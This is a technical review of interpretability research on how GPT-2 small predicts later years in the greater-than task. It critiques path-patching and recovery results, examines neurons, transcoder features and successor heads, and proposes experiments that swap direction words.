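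The list "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" calls for exactly 05, and GPT-2 small often predicts 04. Hanna and colleagues varied the size of the step along with YY, to keep the single-token year 1700 out of the lists, but the step was always larger than one. The next year up was therefore always wrong. (Their main text also says that the model behaved much as it did on the falling list. Both descriptions could be true if the probabilities are spread around YY with a peak just after it.)

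*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that after seeing four members of a sequence, GPT-2 small usually gives the correct next one a probability of around 90% or more. This held on three tasks, including one with number words, although the model couldn't continue number words past twenty. Those sequences advance one place at a time. To continue the list of years, the model would have to work out the size of the step and apply it, but it often seems to move one place instead.

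The exact successor comes closest to this output of the five descriptions of the mechanism, although cutoff sharpness ruled it out for year-span prompts. The probability difference would not detect the error, because 04 is later than 03 and counts as correct.

### Missing later years where they are required

"1732 is smaller than 17" can continue with any ending above 32. GPT-2 small predicts 32, which makes the sentence "1732 is smaller than 1732", and it does the equivalent for every start year. No other prompt in the set spells out the relation between the two numbers so plainly. (The probability difference would be misleading here as well. It counts YY itself as a wrong answer, so a model that put everything on YY would score −1, the same as a model that answered a reversed prompt perfectly.)

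GPT-2 small gives later years on the "ended and started" sentence, where they are wrong, and fails to give them on the "smaller than" sentence, where they are required. The second mistake rules out an easy explanation of the first, that the model identifies the relation a sentence calls for but can only produce answers in one direction, because the "smaller than" prompt requires the direction the model is good at. The model also does well on prices and bare lists, which rules out the explanation that it only produces later numbers in sentences about events.

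One guess that would help explain both mistakes is that GPT-2 small's predictions depend much more on the kind of text a prompt resembles than on the relation it expresses. Spans, price ranges and lists of years usually put the lower number first. The reversed prompt looks almost exactly like an ordinary span, so the model would complete it like one. Sentences saying that one year is smaller than another are presumably rare, and the model may have learned only to repeat the number.

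The paper doesn't include the companion prompt "17YY is larger than 17", which would help to test this. If GPT-2 small repeated YY there too, that would suggest it repeats YY in explicit comparisons whatever they assert. If it didn't, the word "smaller" must be having some effect, possibly by cancelling a tendency to output later years.

Most of the conclusions above also depend on a single template, in which the nouns vary but the surrounding wording doesn't. This matters because there is evidence that GPT-2 small's internal processing differs between wordings of the same task.

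In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied three tasks, including greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts written in several templates and estimated how much each connection inside the model mattered for each prompt. In every case, the model relied on different sets of connections for different templates, even though a person would say the task hadn't changed. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no important connections in common.

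Different connections can produce the same output, so Wu and colleagues haven't shown that a second phrasing of the reversed prompt would get a different answer. But it would be risky to assume that it would get the same one. Running the started-and-ended pair in a dozen phrasings and measuring the probability difference for each would take little compute and provide much stronger evidence for the main result on reversed prompts.

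## Whether the same circuit produces the wrong answers

GPT-2 small predicts that a war ending in 1732 started after 1732. The output alone doesn't show which part of the model causes this mistake, so Hanna and colleagues repeated path patching on the other prompts, again taking the replacement values from copies of the prompts with 01 in place of YY. When the results for a prompt resembled those for year-span prompts, they also measured the year-span circuit's recovery on that prompt.

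### Patching on reversed prompts

Roughly the same components matter on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" as on the year-span prompt, but patching them here improves the model's answers.

The components do the same thing on both kinds of prompt, and the sign flips because the scoring changes. The 1701 copy makes MLP 10 raise the years 02 to 32 as well, so the years after 32 lose their advantage. This lowers the score on a year-span prompt, where later years are right, and raises it on a reversed prompt, where earlier years are right.

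A component that promoted earlier years would raise the endings 01 through 31 when given 1732 and almost nothing when given 1701, so patching it would make the answers to a reversed prompt worse. The observed effect is the opposite. This is good evidence that the circuit pushes towards later years on these prompts, which counts against a two-way comparison.

It is weaker evidence that the model would answer correctly without the circuit. Given the 1701 copy, the whole model would presumably predict years from 1702 to about 1720. These would count as right because they are all before 1732, but the model would be making the same mistake about a different year. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports a negative score for GPT-2 small on corrupted year-span prompts, and a similar result on reversed prompts would look like success.

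Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a similar problem in a naming task in *Copying Before Suppression*. Early in training, the language model Pythia-160M tended to choose the wrong one of two names. Replacing its internal state at the repeated name with the state from another prompt improved the score by 0.953. A random vector of the same size improved it by 0.920, so nearly all of the benefit came from disrupting the old state rather than importing a new name.

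Hanna and colleagues don't report a control like this for reversed prompts. A simple one would use 98 as the replacement year instead of 01. A mechanism that promotes later years would then promote only 99, which is still a wrong answer. If the answers improved anyway, the improvement would have to come from removing the original promotion of later years.

The patching results also give limited evidence that GPT-2 small has no correct mechanism for earlier years that a stronger one outweighs. Patching such a mechanism would make the answers worse, so it should stand out on the heatmaps of patching effects. Hanna and colleagues mention no such component and describe the heatmaps as similar to those for year-span prompts. However, the heatmaps for reversed prompts cover only direct contributions to the output, and a weak component would be easy to miss.

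### How much of the later-year preference the circuit reproduces

The table gives the results of testing the whole circuit.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Recovery by the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Year-span | Later | 89.5% |
| "Started in ... and ended in" | Later | 98.8% |
| Price range | Later | 88.9% |
| Rising list | Later | 67.8%, or 90.3% with three more components |
| "Ended in ... and started in" | Earlier | Over 90% |
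| "7YY BC to the year 7" | Earlier | Over 90% |
| Random list | None | Circuit involved, no figure given |
| Falling list, fixed-step list, "smaller than" | Varies | Other heads and MLPs involved |

On a reversed prompt, recovery is the share of the full model's wrong preference that remains when only the circuit is left intact. If the full model scored −0.80 with earlier years counted as right, a circuit with 90% recovery would score −0.72. That circuit would account for most of the wrong preference, whether the preference was strong or weak.

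The recovery figures provide a second check for a competing mechanism. Suppose the circuit alone would produce a later-year score of 0.80, but another part of the model uses YY to promote earlier years and lowers the score to 0.50. In the recovery test, that other part receives 1701, so it has almost no earlier years to promote. The score would rise to 0.80, a recovery of 160%. "Over 90%" doesn't strictly exclude this, but Hanna and colleagues would probably have remarked on a figure that high. A strong competing mechanism that depends on YY therefore looks unlikely. There could still be a signal that lowers late years regardless of YY, because it would be present in both copies of the prompt and the test wouldn't detect it.

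The two controls with words show that the circuit also works where later answers are right. The main text gives the price result as 88.9%, while an appendix gives over 90% for both controls. The two figures might come from different prompts, since the appendix is also unclear about which prompt one of its heatmaps shows.

A gap of one or two percentage points matters little, because recovery figures depend heavily on how they are measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names. Its original recovery was 87%, but reasonable changes to the method gave figures above 100% or below 0%. Even averaging the percentage over prompts, instead of dividing one average by another, raised the result substantially. The figures for the year prompts are more comparable with each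 other because Hanna and colleagues used the same procedure throughout, and the drop to 67.8% on the rising list is too large to ignore.

They traced the drop to MLP 7, which feeds MLP 8 on this prompt and depends on heads 7.11 and 6.1. Adding all three to the circuit brought recovery to 90.3%. They chose these components by patching the same kind of prompt, so the improvement isn't surprising. Head 7.11 also takes part in counting tasks, which would fit a prompt made entirely of numbers.

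The list's circuit may be closer to the original than this suggests, because the poster by Hanna and colleagues already includes head 6.1 and some of the paper's captions include head 7.11. If those versions are right, MLP 7 is the only new component.

A circuit found on one prompt doesn't necessarily achieve high recovery on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on variants of the same task across three models, including GPT-2 small, though they didn't use the year task. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked on each other's prompts. In another 86 pairs, one circuit worked on the other's prompts but not the reverse, and in seven pairs neither did. By comparison, the year-span circuit performs very well, recovering over 90% on a prompt that reverses the meaning of the original.

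A circuit can score well on two kinds of prompt without doing the same thing on both, because it can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2, using an even mix of addition problems and prompts about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 would match the full model. A circuit found on addition alone scored only −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition.

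This is less of a worry for the year-span circuit, because Hanna and colleagues found it with a single template. It could still apply within a component, since MLP 10 might use different groups of neurons for year-span and reversed prompts. Logit-lens heatmaps would help check whether MLPs 9 and 10 still raise every later year on reversed prompts. In the appendix, Hanna and colleagues say they provide such heatmaps, but the figures for these prompts show only output probabilities and patching effects. The evidence that the MLPs do the same thing on reversed prompts is therefore indirect, coming from the sign of the patching effects and the recovery figures.

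### Random lists and the prompts that use other components

Hanna and colleagues also ran a circuit analysis on random lists of years and found that the year-span circuit produces the preference for later years. They conclude that "whenever we see this greater-than behavior, our circuit is responsible". That is a strong claim to base on a few prompts, and their own results on the fixed-step list fit it poorly. GPT-2 small often answers 04 there, which is wrong but still later than 03, yet they report that the model uses other components on that list.

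The random-list result is also harder to interpret than the others. Changing 1732 to 1701 in a started-and-ended sentence changes only the year, but the same kind of change in a random list can also affect the order. For example, "1741, 1718, 1763, 17" ends with a rise, but its 01 copy, "1741, 1718, 1701, 17", ends with a fall. If Hanna and colleagues made the copies in the usual way, patching could pick up components that respond to the order of the list as well as those that carry the last year.

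The paper doesn't include a recovery figure for random lists or the lengths of those lists. Length matters because the preference for later years fades on longer lists. Patching could show whether the circuit's effect weakens on longer lists or another part of the model cancels it. The test would measure the circuit's direct effect on the logits with three items and with 20. A constant effect would suggest that the circuit favours later years regardless of the list, while a shrinking effect would suggest that its expectation depends on the list.

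Hanna and colleagues say that GPT-2 small relies on "another set of heads and MLPs entirely" for the falling list, the fixed-step list and "1732 is smaller than 17". But the paper doesn't name those components, and for these three prompts it shows only output probabilities, not patching results.

For the "smaller than" prompt, the choice of score could hide the effect of the circuit's heads. The model's answer there is YY itself, and the heads in the year-span circuit push the output toward YY, so they may well produce that answer. Suppose they do, and patching them changes the answer from 32 to 01. Both answers count as wrong under the probability difference, which stays at −1, so the heads would seem to have no effect even though they determined the answer. Hanna and colleagues don't say which score they used for this prompt. A better one would be the probability of YY minus the probability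 of 01.

The contrast between the rising and falling lists is more convincing because the outputs clearly differ. The year-span circuit accounts for most of the model's output on the rising list and reportedly none of it on the falling one. If that is right, the years listed before the final one affect whether the circuit contributes, and the trigger is more specific than "a year followed by the start of another year".

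### What changing only the year leaves untested

None of these experiments can find the trigger directly. Both copies of a reversed prompt contain "ended" and "started" in the same places, so path patching misses any component that responds only to those words. The recovery test also misses such components.

Suppose a head outside the circuit detects that the sentence is about a span of time, and its output switches on MLP 10. The head would still do this during the recovery test, because the rest of the model still receives a sentence about a span of time. The circuit could then reach 100% recovery while depending completely on a head outside it.

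Miller and colleagues describe this as a general property of the method. Replacing a component's output with its value from another prompt removes only the information that differs between the prompts. They show the effect in a tiny model built to run a known program, which calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model supplies the characters' positions. These are the same in every input, so replacing them with those from another input changes nothing, and the test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the program.

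They apply the same reasoning to the naming circuit in GPT-2 small. Zeroing components can reveal the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages from similar prompts isolates the mechanism that determines which name. For the year-span circuit, the corresponding distinction is between what triggers the circuit and what it computes. However, zeroing can put a model into states that never occur in normal use, so a component might seem important because the model needs it for ordinary grammar.

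Hanna and colleagues built this limitation into their method on purpose. They advise other researchers to choose original and replacement prompts that activate the same circuit and differ by only one or two tokens. This is a sensible way to find what carries the year and what uses it, but because both prompts activate the circuit, the method can't find what switches it on.

Part of the trigger could lie in the queries of the circuit's attention heads. Hanna and colleagues left the inputs to these queries out of their analysis. An attention head also uses keys, which determine how strongly each earlier token attracts attention, and values, which carry the information the head copies. Patching the queries and keys together lowered performance by 15%, while patching the values disrupted it entirely. The 15% drop came from changing the year, so it doesn't show what would happen if the wording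 changed.

Word order makes the queries especially interesting on reversed prompts. In GPT-2 small, each position can use information only from its own token and earlier ones. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the word "ended" comes before the 32 and can affect the keys and values there. Because "started" comes after the 32, it can affect the prediction only through later positions, including the queries and MLPs at the final "17". Patching that traces the year back from the 32 would therefore miss any effect of "started".

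The queries alone probably don't determine whether GPT-2 small favours later years. On the "smaller than" prompt, the model repeats YY, so some component must move YY to the end of the sentence, yet the model doesn't favour later years. The late MLPs may need a second signal before they raise the probability of later years, or the heads that move YY on this prompt may write it in a form that those MLPs don't use.

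### The missing experiment on direction words

A more direct test would hold the year fixed and change the direction words. The existing prompts already provide a suitable pair:

- "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17"
- "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17"

The experiment would have four steps:

1. Run both sentences and record how much probability each gives to years after 1732.
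2. Run the first sentence again, replacing one component's contribution with its value from the second. Record how far the prediction moves towards that of the second sentence.
3. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat for every head and MLP.
4. For the components that matter, trace their inputs back to the positions of "started" and "ended", including the routes through the queries of the circuit's heads.

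If the model gives later years nearly the same probability after both sentences, there is almost no difference to trace, and the remaining steps aren't worth doing. If the gap is large, those steps would show where it comes from. A change in the output of MLPs 9 to 11 would mean that information about direction reaches the circuit, even if it isn't enough to reverse the answer. A change elsewhere would suggest that another part of the model carries some information about direction but affects the answer less than the circuit does.

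Hanna and colleagues patched the year in each sentence separately, and both times they found similar components and got high recovery. Swapping the words therefore doesn't turn the circuit off or reverse its effect. It might still weaken the effect, and similar-looking heatmaps would not rule that out.

This experiment would test whether the circuit is sensitive to direction, but it might not reveal what activates the circuit. The circuit is active on both sentences, so anything they share, such as two mentions of "in the year", would again go undetected. Finding the trigger requires a pair in which the circuit acts on only one prompt. Rising and falling lists that end in the same year would work well:

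- "1705, 1711, 1718, 1726, 1732, 17"
- "1757, 1751, 1744, 1738, 1732, 17"

The lists would have to use only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, so that the positions match. A researcher could then copy only the heads' queries from the rising list into the falling one. If the preference for later years returned, part of the trigger would be in the queries. If it didn't, the researcher could next test the other inputs to the late MLPs. This would need little computing power, since the original path-patching experiments each took no more than an hour on a single GPU.

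No published study appears to have run either version. Later researchers have reused the year task many times, but mostly with the original kind of replacement. Shi and colleagues changed the start year to 01, as did *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which 1363 becomes 1301 and nothing else changes. Dahiya and Blondin used other start years besides 01, but their paired prompts still differed only in the year.

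*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* comes closest to changing something else, because it averages over sentences with impossible end years. This changes whether a correct answer exists, but it doesn't swap the words that determine whether the answer should be a later or earlier year.

Re-tests in GPT-2 small limit how much of the behavior can be attributed to the circuit. Shi and colleagues found that some task-relevant information survives outside a simplified version of it, so calling the circuit "responsible" can't mean that it alone produces the behavior. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* found circuits with similar faithfulness and orders of magnitude fewer connections by treating each position separately, so high faithfulness doesn't show that one particular set of connections is the mechanism. That study also kept only prompts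 for which the model made valid predictions, which would exclude most reversed prompts if "valid" meant an earlier year.

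## What the circuit's MLP neurons and features respond to

MLP 10 has a larger direct effect on the answer than MLP 8 or MLP 9, but patching it as a whole doesn't show how its 3,072 neurons produce the triangle. Hanna and colleagues therefore patched each neuron's direct contribution to the logits, one at a time, with values from the 01-dataset. Patching most neurons barely changed the score, and the researchers then examined the few that mattered.

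### Why no single neuron computes greater-than

A neuron reads the vector at its position in the text and computes one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector to the running sum, multiplied by that activation. Under the logit lens, the fixed vector becomes a fixed profile, which pushes some end years up and others down. For a start year $s$ and a candidate end year $e$, the neuron's contribution to the logit of $e$ is

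$$a(s)\times w(e)$$

where $a$ is the activation and $w$ is the profile. The start year can make the profile stronger or weaker, but it can't slide the profile along the century, and greater-than needs it to slide. A neuron that pushes 33 above 32 for a war that began in 1732 will do the same for a war that began in 1780, if it is active at all, although both years are then wrong.

The individual neurons look as this argument predicts. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers every end year when the start year is in roughly the last ten of the century. The fourth always raises late years, whatever YY is. (Goodfire captions the top three neurons as showing "clear greater-than behavior", but Hanna and colleagues say that none of them computes greater-than alone, and the fixed profile means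 that none could.)

The fourth neuron's high rank is a little odd. Patching with the 01-dataset would show no effect for a neuron equally active for every start year, so this one must behave differently at 01. This may be because head 7.10 attends weakly to the year token at 01.

The summed effects of the top ten neurons form a rough greater-than pattern. Summing the top 100 or 200 gives a much better one, with a consistent rise between YY and YY+1. Patching the ten as a group has the same effect as adding up their separate effects, so the pattern isn't an artefact of patching them one by one.

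Linear algebra shows why ten neurons can approximate greater-than well. The comparison can be written as a table with a row for each of the 97 start years and a column for each end year from 01 to 99, with 1 where the end year is later and 0 elsewhere. Each neuron contributes a table of the product form above, and the layer adds these tables up. Because the 97 rows are linearly independent, an exact copy requires at least 97 neurons, but an approximation requires far fewer. Only the differences within each row matter, because a push shared by all end years can't separate right ones from wrong ones. The best possible single neuron would reproduce about 61% of the squared variation within rows, and the best possible ten about 94%. Most of the remaining error would be near the boundary between right and wrong years, so the top-ten pattern should be blurred there and the top-100 pattern sharper.

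The best single neuron in this calculation raises late years and lowers early ones, whatever the start year. Alone, it would produce a preference for late years. But a sum that computes greater-than would naturally include such a neuron, so finding one like the fourth is not evidence that the circuit as a whole merely prefers late years.

The neuron results for MLP 10 favour a fixed greater-than. The layer as a whole raises all the later years, whereas a broad successor would raise only the next decade or two. The rise just after YY would fit either. Hanna and colleagues report the same division of labour among neurons in the other MLPs, but they show the neurons only for MLP 10.

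### The order of the years and what happens when it is erased

If the MLPs compute later years by a rule, they need the start year in a form that preserves order. Hanna and colleagues looked for such a form with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They used 97 sentences, one for each start year, and found an ordered curve in the inputs to the late MLPs. The curve also appears in the output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, but not in the output of head 7.8, which isn't.

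GPT-2's embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any processing, already contain this order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads only need to join this cluster to the rest and move the result to the end of the sentence.

None of this shows that the MLPs use the order. Removing the main directions had little effect, so the researchers also tried LEACE, a more thorough method that erases whatever a linear readout could recover about a property. Using it to erase YY from the heads' output reduced the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%. The researchers describe this as only slightly lower and conclude that the ordered year information may not fully explain the model's ability.

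The 64.7% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a preference for late years could produce it. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 65 to 99 would average 65%, almost the same score. The erased model might have lost the start year completely and defaulted to late years, or it might have kept most of the information in a form that only a non-linear component such as an MLP can read. Cutoff sharpness would help distinguish these cases, since it would be near zero in the first, but the paper doesn't report it for this test.

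How to interpret the erasure also depends on whether it treated YY as a single number or as 97 separate labels. A single number could be erased by removing one direction, which would leave much of a two-dimensional curve in place, whereas erasing the labels would require removing many more directions. The paper doesn't specify which was used, so the ordered curve remains a plausible input to a rule, but there is no good evidence for or against the MLPs using it.

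### Transcoder features in MLP 10

Neurons may be the wrong units for this question, because a pattern that a person would recognise, such as "a year in the thirties", can be spread over many neurons that each also take part in other patterns. A transcoder is a wider network designed to avoid this problem when substituted for an MLP. It is trained to produce the MLP's outputs from the MLP's inputs while keeping nearly all of its units, called features, at zero on any given token.

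Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used the year task as a case study in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They found a handful of features in MLP 10's transcoder that respond to ranges of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow. The start year reaches these features through head 9.1, which is also a successor head.

A feature of this kind raises the same end years whenever the start year is in a certain range. Like a neuron, it therefore can't place the cutoff correctly for every start year in its range. For example, a feature that covered start years from 30 to 39 and raised every end year from 40 up would correctly raise 1745 for any of those start years. But it wouldn't help separate 1731 from 1733 when the start year is 1732, so other features would have to do that.

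Range features fit either a fixed greater-than or a broad successor, depending on how far the years they raise extend. They don't fit a late-year preference well, because they respond to the start year. They also don't fit an exact successor well, because they raise many years at once.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared features with neurons by measuring how well a limited number of each could support the task. The features did better, but only when there were fewer than 24 of them. Neurons were bound to catch up, because all 3,072 together are the original MLP, while a complete transcoder only approximates it. Features are still more useful for explaining the behaviour with a short list.

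Later work suggests that the choice between neurons and features matters less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of substitute network. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. That is close to the 100 or 200 neurons that give a good greater-than pattern in MLP 10, but the tasks are too different to draw much from the similarity.

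Including transcoder feature 5315 made performance worse. Its effect was about the same across end years, so it did little to separate later years from earlier ones. A feature that pushed every year down equally would leave their proportions unchanged but shift probability to other tokens, which would lower the score. That may not be the reason here, but the result still shows that a component can be active on the task without helping to solve it.

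### Goodfire's cross-layer features

Goodfire's replication, which Goodfire lists under 11 June 2025, used cross-layer transcoders, a newer kind of substitute for MLPs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Circuit Tracing*. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, whereas each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input to one layer's MLP and helps imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore stand in for work that GPT-2 does over several layers.

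The version for GPT-2 small had 49,152 features in each layer, or 589,824 in total. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text. Its token accuracy was 59%, so a model using only the substitute would often predict a different token from GPT-2. To limit this problem, the researchers studied the year task with a version that adds back the difference between the substitute's output and the real output.

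They began with one sentence, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that most influenced it. They then ran the same sentence with about 100 different start years and mapped which end years each feature raised or lowered. The table lists some of the features they picked out as clear or interesting.

| Feature | Start years for which it is active | End years it raises | Closest description |
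|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above about 12, most strongly above 60 | Late-year preference |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Above 10, up to about 30 | Broad successor |
| 349410 | 11 | Around 11 | None clearly |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range | Broad successor, for low start years |
| 399423 | Odd | Even | Exact successor, in part |
| 475549 | Mostly those ending in 1 | Those ending in 2 | Exact successor, in part |

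Feature 425104, in layer 8, had the most influence on the prediction of 18. It raises 62 even when the start year is 90, which Goodfire contrasts with the maps for Hanna and colleagues' neurons. But a cross-layer feature has a fixed profile. It adds one vector for each later layer, and the same activation multiplies all of them, so their sum always has the same shape. Any feature active at both 11 and 90 therefore has to favour the same end years for both. The lack of a moving cutoff in one feature's map is therefore weak evidence about whether the features together have one.

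Feature 461858 is the best match for a broad successor. It activates only for a narrow band of start years, promoting years in the next couple of decades and suppressing later ones. If similar features covered the rest of the century and nothing else contributed, the model would favour the next 15 to 20 years, much as it actually does.

Feature 402486 favours small numbers and lowers large ones, so Goodfire describes it as an "inverse greater-than mechanism". That description seems too strong, because the reported pattern doesn't show the feature favouring years below YY over those just above it, as a mechanism for earlier years would. For a start year of 11, the low range includes 12 to 26, which are correct answers, and a broad successor also lowers distant years.

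The features for parity and final digits fit neither greater-than nor a broad successor especially well. Adding one always turns an odd number into an even one, and a final 1 into a final 2, so these features could be parts of an exact successor. However, feature 475549 raises years ending in 2 generally, most of which are not the next year. The parity feature also responds just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", which suggests a broader role than counting. Another feature raises multiples of five, perhaps because people often round dates.

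### Whether narrow rules can add up to greater-than

Narrow rules can add up to a fixed greater-than, even if none of them looks like a comparison. Suppose one rule for each decade raises all the later decades, and one rule for each start year raises the later years within its decade. For 1732, the decade rule raises 40 to 99 and the start-year rule raises 33 to 39. Together they raise every year after 1732 and no others.

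Whether the circuit deserves the name "greater-than" depends on the combined effect of its features. Goodfire shows maps for individual features but not for their sum, so we can't tell from its results whether the features together amount to a fixed greater-than or a broad successor. The logit lens on the whole of MLP 10 shows the sum over neurons rather than features. It has the triangular shape of a fixed greater-than, which is compatible with individual features being narrow.

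They are also weak evidence that GPT-2 itself works by lookup. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by several research groups coordinated by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Its example is addition. Other work found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but transcoders applied to the same task produced features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a transcoder for preserving information, not geometry.

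The same thing could have happened with the start years, which GPT-2 represents along an ordered curve. A transcoder might cut that curve into segments and give each segment a feature. Features for start years from 6 to 14, or for 11 alone, would then reflect how the transcoder describes the computation more than how GPT-2 performs it.

Using a single 1711 sentence favoured features specific to 11 and left out any that are active only above 30. The missing features would include those that cancel feature 425104's push towards 62 when the start year is 90. Goodfire's researchers suspect that other prompts would reveal many more narrow features like 461858, but they didn't search for them. They suggest that combining several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit.

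The maps also often don't match the texts on which the features are most active. In ordinary text, feature 425104 is active just before the later years in a chronology, including one in Roman numerals, so it looks sensitive to the preceding dates. But on the year task, it favours high numbers almost regardless of the start year. Feature 349410's map is blank except at 11, but in ordinary text the feature is active before numbers under 30 in timestamps, forum posts and technical documents.

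Goodfire can't explain the disagreement, and suggests that studying a feature alone may hide how it interacts with others. A simpler partial explanation may be that the texts show when a feature becomes active, while the maps show what it does in about 100 versions of one sentence. A feature that becomes active whenever a large number is likely to come next would be active before the later dates in a chronology without comparing anything. Likewise, "only when the start year is 11" may be true of the war sentence but false of text in general, which would make 349410 a poor example of a lookup.

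Neither feature study used reversed prompts, so neither can show whether the same features are active when the correct answer is an earlier year. A researcher could check this by running "The war started in the year 1711 and ended in the year 17" with "started" and "ended" in their original order and then swapped, and comparing the activations of features 425104, 461858 and 402486. If the first two stayed the same, that would support the view that GPT-2 runs the same computation on both sentences. Feature 402486 favours low years, so a rise in its activation after the swap would suggest that information about direction reaches the features, even though the model still gives the wrong answer.

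## Components shared with counting and sequence tasks

The strongest case for a successor description starts with head 9.1, which is part of the year-span circuit and also helps GPT-2 small count. Given 78, it raises 79 more than any other token. If the model predicts the end year with the same mechanism it uses to count, "carry on from the last number" may describe that mechanism better than "greater-than".

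### How a successor score works

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez scored GPT-2 small's attention heads on how well they move from one number to the next. The score ignores the rest of the sentence and measures what a head would write if it attended to a single number. For 78, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the vector at the "78" token after MLP 0 has processed it.
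2. Multiply it by the head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head passes on from a token it attends to.
3. Apply the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Count a success if 79 is among the five highest logits.

The successor score is the percentage of successes. Head 9.1 scored 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 90.63% on number words, compared with averages of 3.29% and 2.97% over all heads.

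Head 9.1's high score shows that it concentrates on numbers just after the one it receives. A head that raised every later number up to 99 equally would score only about 19%, with ties broken at random. But 9.1 isn't necessarily an exact successor, because other numbers can also rank high. For 78, its top three tokens were 79, 80 and 81. On its own, 9.1 looks more like a broad successor than a fixed greater-than.

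Lan and colleagues also calculated a copy score, which counts how often the original number is among the five highest logits. Head 9.1 scored 59%. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so for at least 46% of numerals the head raises both the number and its successor.

The test in *Successor Heads* is stricter in that the next item must rank above every other member of its own series, such as all the other days of the week, but more lenient in that it doesn't have to rank above unrelated words. A head qualifies if it passes for more than half of the items in eight series, including numbers up to 200, months and letters. The paper also reports that in GPT-2 small, a readout of the model's state just after MLP 0 gave the next item less than 1% of the time, so the step forward must happen later in the model.

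### The counting circuit in GPT-2 small

Lan and colleagues then looked for the circuits that continue series of numerals, number words or months. Their prompts were runs of short sentences. In one, Anne was born in 2, Chelsea in 3, Jeremy in 4 and Craig in 5, and the model had to supply the number for Elizabeth. The score was the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last one given. They removed heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each output with its average over prompts with scrambled series, and kept a component in the circuit if removing it lowered the score below 80% of the full model's.

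They propose that the three circuits share a chain of components. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a series, head 7.11 carries information about the series to the end of the text, head 9.1 attends strongly to the most recent member, and MLP 9 does most of the computation that produces the next one. The table shows how much of the score is lost when each component is removed.

| Component removed | Removed from | Numerals | Number words | Months |
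|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.1 | Counting circuit | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Head 9.1 | Full model | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| Head 7.11 | Counting circuit | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Head 7.11 | Full model | 47% | 62% | 47% |
| MLP 8 | Full model | 25% | 43% | 41% |
| MLP 9 | Full model | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| MLP 10 | Full model | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| MLP 11 | Full model | 21% | 25% | 20% |

(The main text puts the cost of removing MLP 9 at more than 90% on all three tasks, but the paper's own table has the lower figures given here.)

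All four MLPs of the year-span circuit matter for counting, and head 7.11 is one of the components that must be added to the circuit for it to handle rising lists of years. Lan and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer on lists of numerals. At some point between MLPs 6 and 8, the model's top prediction was the last number in the list, and from MLP 9 onwards it was the next number. On year-span prompts, the triangle of later years also first appears at MLP 9, so the model seems to shift from the last number to later ones at the same layer in both tasks.

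However, the full-model figures weaken the case for head 9.1. Numerals are the closest of the three tasks to years, and the full model loses only 9% of its score on them without this head. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small has backup routes for numerals. Head 7.11 matters more, but its proposed role is to move information, which would be as useful for comparison as for counting.

### Next-day prediction

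A second study of GPT-2 small supports a similar view of head 9.1, using a different task. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the model seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Of the 144 heads, only 9.1 ranked the correct day above the other six on every prompt. It was also the only head to rank the correct month first for 11 of the 12 months.

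Lan and colleagues found that head 9.1 doesn't output months. For "August", its top tokens were pieces of "eighth" and "ninth". The two results are compatible, because a head can rank September above the other months and still rank "ninth" above all of them.

This study adds evidence from another task and test, but it isn't fully independent of the rest of the literature. Two of its researchers also wrote *Successor Heads*, which grew out of the same project.

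GPT-2 small was bad at supplying the next number in a similar prompt. When Gould and colleagues stripped the model down and made head 9.1 attend only to the given number, it answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly. So having a successor head doesn't mean the model will count whenever it sees a number. Something in the sentence still has to direct the head to the number, and how this happens is unexplained for both counting and years.

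Gould and colleagues also offer a different account of MLP 9. They compared the logits for the seven days of the week before and after this layer, and found that it shifted them from the given day to the next one. They think its main purpose is "decopying", which means lowering the logit of an item that earlier heads have copied to the end of the sentence.

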